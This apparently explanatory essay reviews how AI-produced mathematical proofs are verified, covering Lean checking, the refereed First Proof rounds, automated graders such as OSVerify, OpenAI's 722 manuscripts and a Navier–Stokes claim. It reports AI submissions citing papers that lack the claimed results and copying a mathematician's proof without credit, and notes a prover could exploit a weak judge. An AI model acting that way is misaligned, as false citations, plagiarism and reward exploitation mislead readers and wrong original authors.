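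Astra's argument builds a sequence of increasingly large square matrices whose determinants shrink to 0, and turns them into sets with the required property. While trying to understand it, Bloom reinterpreted it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural. Two different subsets of A have the same sum exactly when some combination of the members of A, with coefficients −1, 0 and 1 that are not all 0, adds up to 0. The lists of whole-number coefficients that make the combination 0 form a lattice. So A has the required property if this lattice contains no point, other than the origin, whose coordinates are all −1, 0 or 1. This view lets mathematicians use what is known about lattices.

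A proof can also establish more than the accepted statement. The Lean theorem for #74, on nearly bipartite graphs, is only that finitely many colours are enough if f(n) grows slowly enough, where f(n) is the number of edges that may have to be removed to make a part with n vertices bipartite. Adamczewski and Bloom read the argument and found that three colours are enough and that f can apparently grow about as fast as log n / log log n.

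The task in #126 was to prove that, for any set of n whole numbers, the number of primes that divide at least one sum of two numbers in the set grows faster than log n. Astra's three distinct arguments show that this number is at least a constant times n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2), respectively. The last result is much stronger than the first, but all three arguments earned the same reward.

Zhang and colleagues relate this work to three stages that Tao distinguishes: generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. They suggest that Lean files could help with digesting, because a program can translate a detailed formal proof back into prose at several levels of detail. So far people have done much of the digesting. Nine mathematicians wrote an explanation of the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and Tao published an explanation of the Jacobian counterexample within two days of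 its announcement. People seem unlikely to keep up that pace for hundreds of results.

### Finding the right statement

A proof checker can reward a proof only if somebody has already chosen the statement to prove. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, writes that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". He describes his research as a search for the most basic situation mathematicians don't yet understand, and problem-solving as secondary.

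If Litt is right, a prover that settled every conjecture it received would still leave much of research undone. *First Proof* (2026), which introduced a set of research problems for testing AI systems, acknowledges that it covers only the final stage of research, after people have chosen the question and the framework. The project's organizers later wrote that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether a system can produce interesting conjectures or definitions.

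AI systems do propose statements, though. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their agent proved a conjecture about spanning trees that a program called Graffiti had generated in 1996. Experiments with AlphaEvolve also helped them formulate two variants of the graph reconstruction conjecture, and the agent proved one. In a more ambitious example from Liu, Henry Bosch suggested that two problems, one about networks of shortest paths and one about billiards, might fit a common framework. Pharos worked for up to an hour and produced a definition that covered both. So a system can find useful definitions as well as proofs, but here a person had already suggested that the two problems might be unified.

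People also decide which statements are worth proving, since Lean accepts a correct proof whether the problem is obscure or famous. The Jacobian conjecture is famous, but Liu says that experts mostly care about dimension 2, which the counterexample doesn't settle. Bloom used to object to using his own website to measure AI progress, partly because many of the problems AI had solved there were obscure and could be solved with slight changes to familiar techniques. He makes an exception for #90, #146 and #183, which were famous in their fields and had many papers written about them.

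### Thirty referees

Human referees can judge much of what Lean ignores. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round of First Proof, which tested this. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The organizers ran four AI systems, which had 24 hours to write solutions in ordinary mathematical language without human help.

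One system failed to produce a solution to one problem, which left 39 submissions. Thirty referees assessed them, two or three to each, without knowing which system wrote each one. The organizers then rated each submission as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. A flaw counted as minor if the referee was so sure an expert could fix it that the correction would not need checking.

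On seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received one of the top two ratings. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that this count combines all four systems, so it is not a 70% score for any one of them. On two more problems, the best submission needed major revisions. On the remaining problem, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, no system made substantial progress.

The referees judged more than correctness. They were impressed by a new approach to a problem about random heat flow that differed from the contributors' own approach. They also noticed that the submissions tended to explain routine steps at length and rush through the hardest ones, sometimes by citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. Lean would have caught the gaps and false citations.

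A Lean proof could copy earlier work without credit and still earn the full reward, so a proof checker would not have caught the copying on Problem 2. Richard Schwartz had published a proof about how short a paper Möbius band can be, and his problem was a variant that used a different class of maps. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. Several of the submissions copied his phrasing line by line, along with his terminology and labels, but did not cite him. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human author who did this would be accused of plagiarism.

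Referees can also assess partial answers to a question whose complete answer is unknown. In Problem 3, each of several independent coins comes up heads with probability p. The problem is to determine for which p the weighted proportion of heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. The contributors had proved this only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, although it may hold up to 1/3. A Lean task would have to fix a range of p in advance, and a prover that proved the claim for only half of that range would receive no reward.

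These judgements take a lot of expert time. The 39 submissions required at least 78 referee reports, and the organizers brought the referees together at Harvard for two days. Every new system needs new reports, while a Lean benchmark can test another model without more refereeing. The formal approach shifts much of the work to the prover.

Referees can miss errors, and they sometimes disagree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested automatic graders on the submissions, keeping only submissions on which the referees agreed. A third round, published in October 2026, tested five systems on ten new problems. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), the referees judged nine of ten solutions correct for the best system, ProofCouncil, and seven for GPT-6 Astra. *From Solvers to Research* notes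 that these counts also allow for minor errors, and that the organizers changed both the scoring and the problems, so the results of the two rounds can't be combined.

AI referees are cheaper but less reliable. OSVerify, which Liu helped develop, uses one agent to propose errors in a written proof and another to check whether they are real. On 94 solutions to First Proof problems, it rejected 58% of the invalid ones while rejecting no more than 5% of the valid ones. A single language model acting as judge could stay within that 5% limit only by accepting everything. The models were deliberately weak, so stronger ones may do better, but a prover trained against such a judge would have many errors to exploit.

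### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's manuscripts have all of these problems. They claim results in many fields, but formal proofs accompany only some of the results. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification, which left readers with only the text to rely on for those results.

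Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three within a day of release and revised 14 more. The faulty steps were presumably not written in Lean, since the checker should have rejected them.

OpenAI says it found these problems in an internal audit. Independent reviewers have since examined a small part of the release. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven manuscripts on prominent problems. Liu reports that experts confirmed the mistakes and that the main conclusions still held after revision. The result suggests that OpenAI's own review missed a good deal, although Liu is not a neutral source on OSVerify and the eleven manuscripts are not a random sample.

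Another outside group has started to formalize manuscripts that lacked complete verification. *Turing Agent* (2026) reports that its system formalized and verified a selection of them, and describes three cases from theoretical computer science. Each such proof settles whether the stated theorem holds, so a referee doesn't have to look for errors.

A proof checker's acceptance doesn't make a manuscript readable. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that a senior colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee tried to read one of the OpenAI manuscripts, about a problem he had long found interesting. He thought it so unclear that, as a journal referee, he would have rejected it immediately. This is one reader's reaction to one manuscript, but a correct proof is of limited use to specialists who can't follow it.

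### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians have long asked whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that such a flow can break down if an outside force acts on the fluid. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop the proof, and formalization and verification took another 17. The Lean proof has about 230,000 lines.

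This claim therefore has a complete formal proof, unlike many of the October manuscripts, but its importance is in dispute. Mint presents it as a proposed solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Liu stresses that it does not settle the unforced problem, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. The official description of the prize problem allows a suitably smooth outside force in a proof of breakdown, so a forced solution could satisfy the wording and still leave open the case that interests many mathematicians most. Critics have also questioned whether the Lean statement matches the written claim.

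Checking a proof in Lean also can't determine who deserves credit for it, because the proof is equally valid whoever had the ideas. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, according to 24 Kanal. OpenAI denied it.

On November 20, 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of breakdown without an outside force, along with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. They had relied heavily on AI. When Liu wrote later that month, nobody had independently checked the proof, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet released its numerical part.
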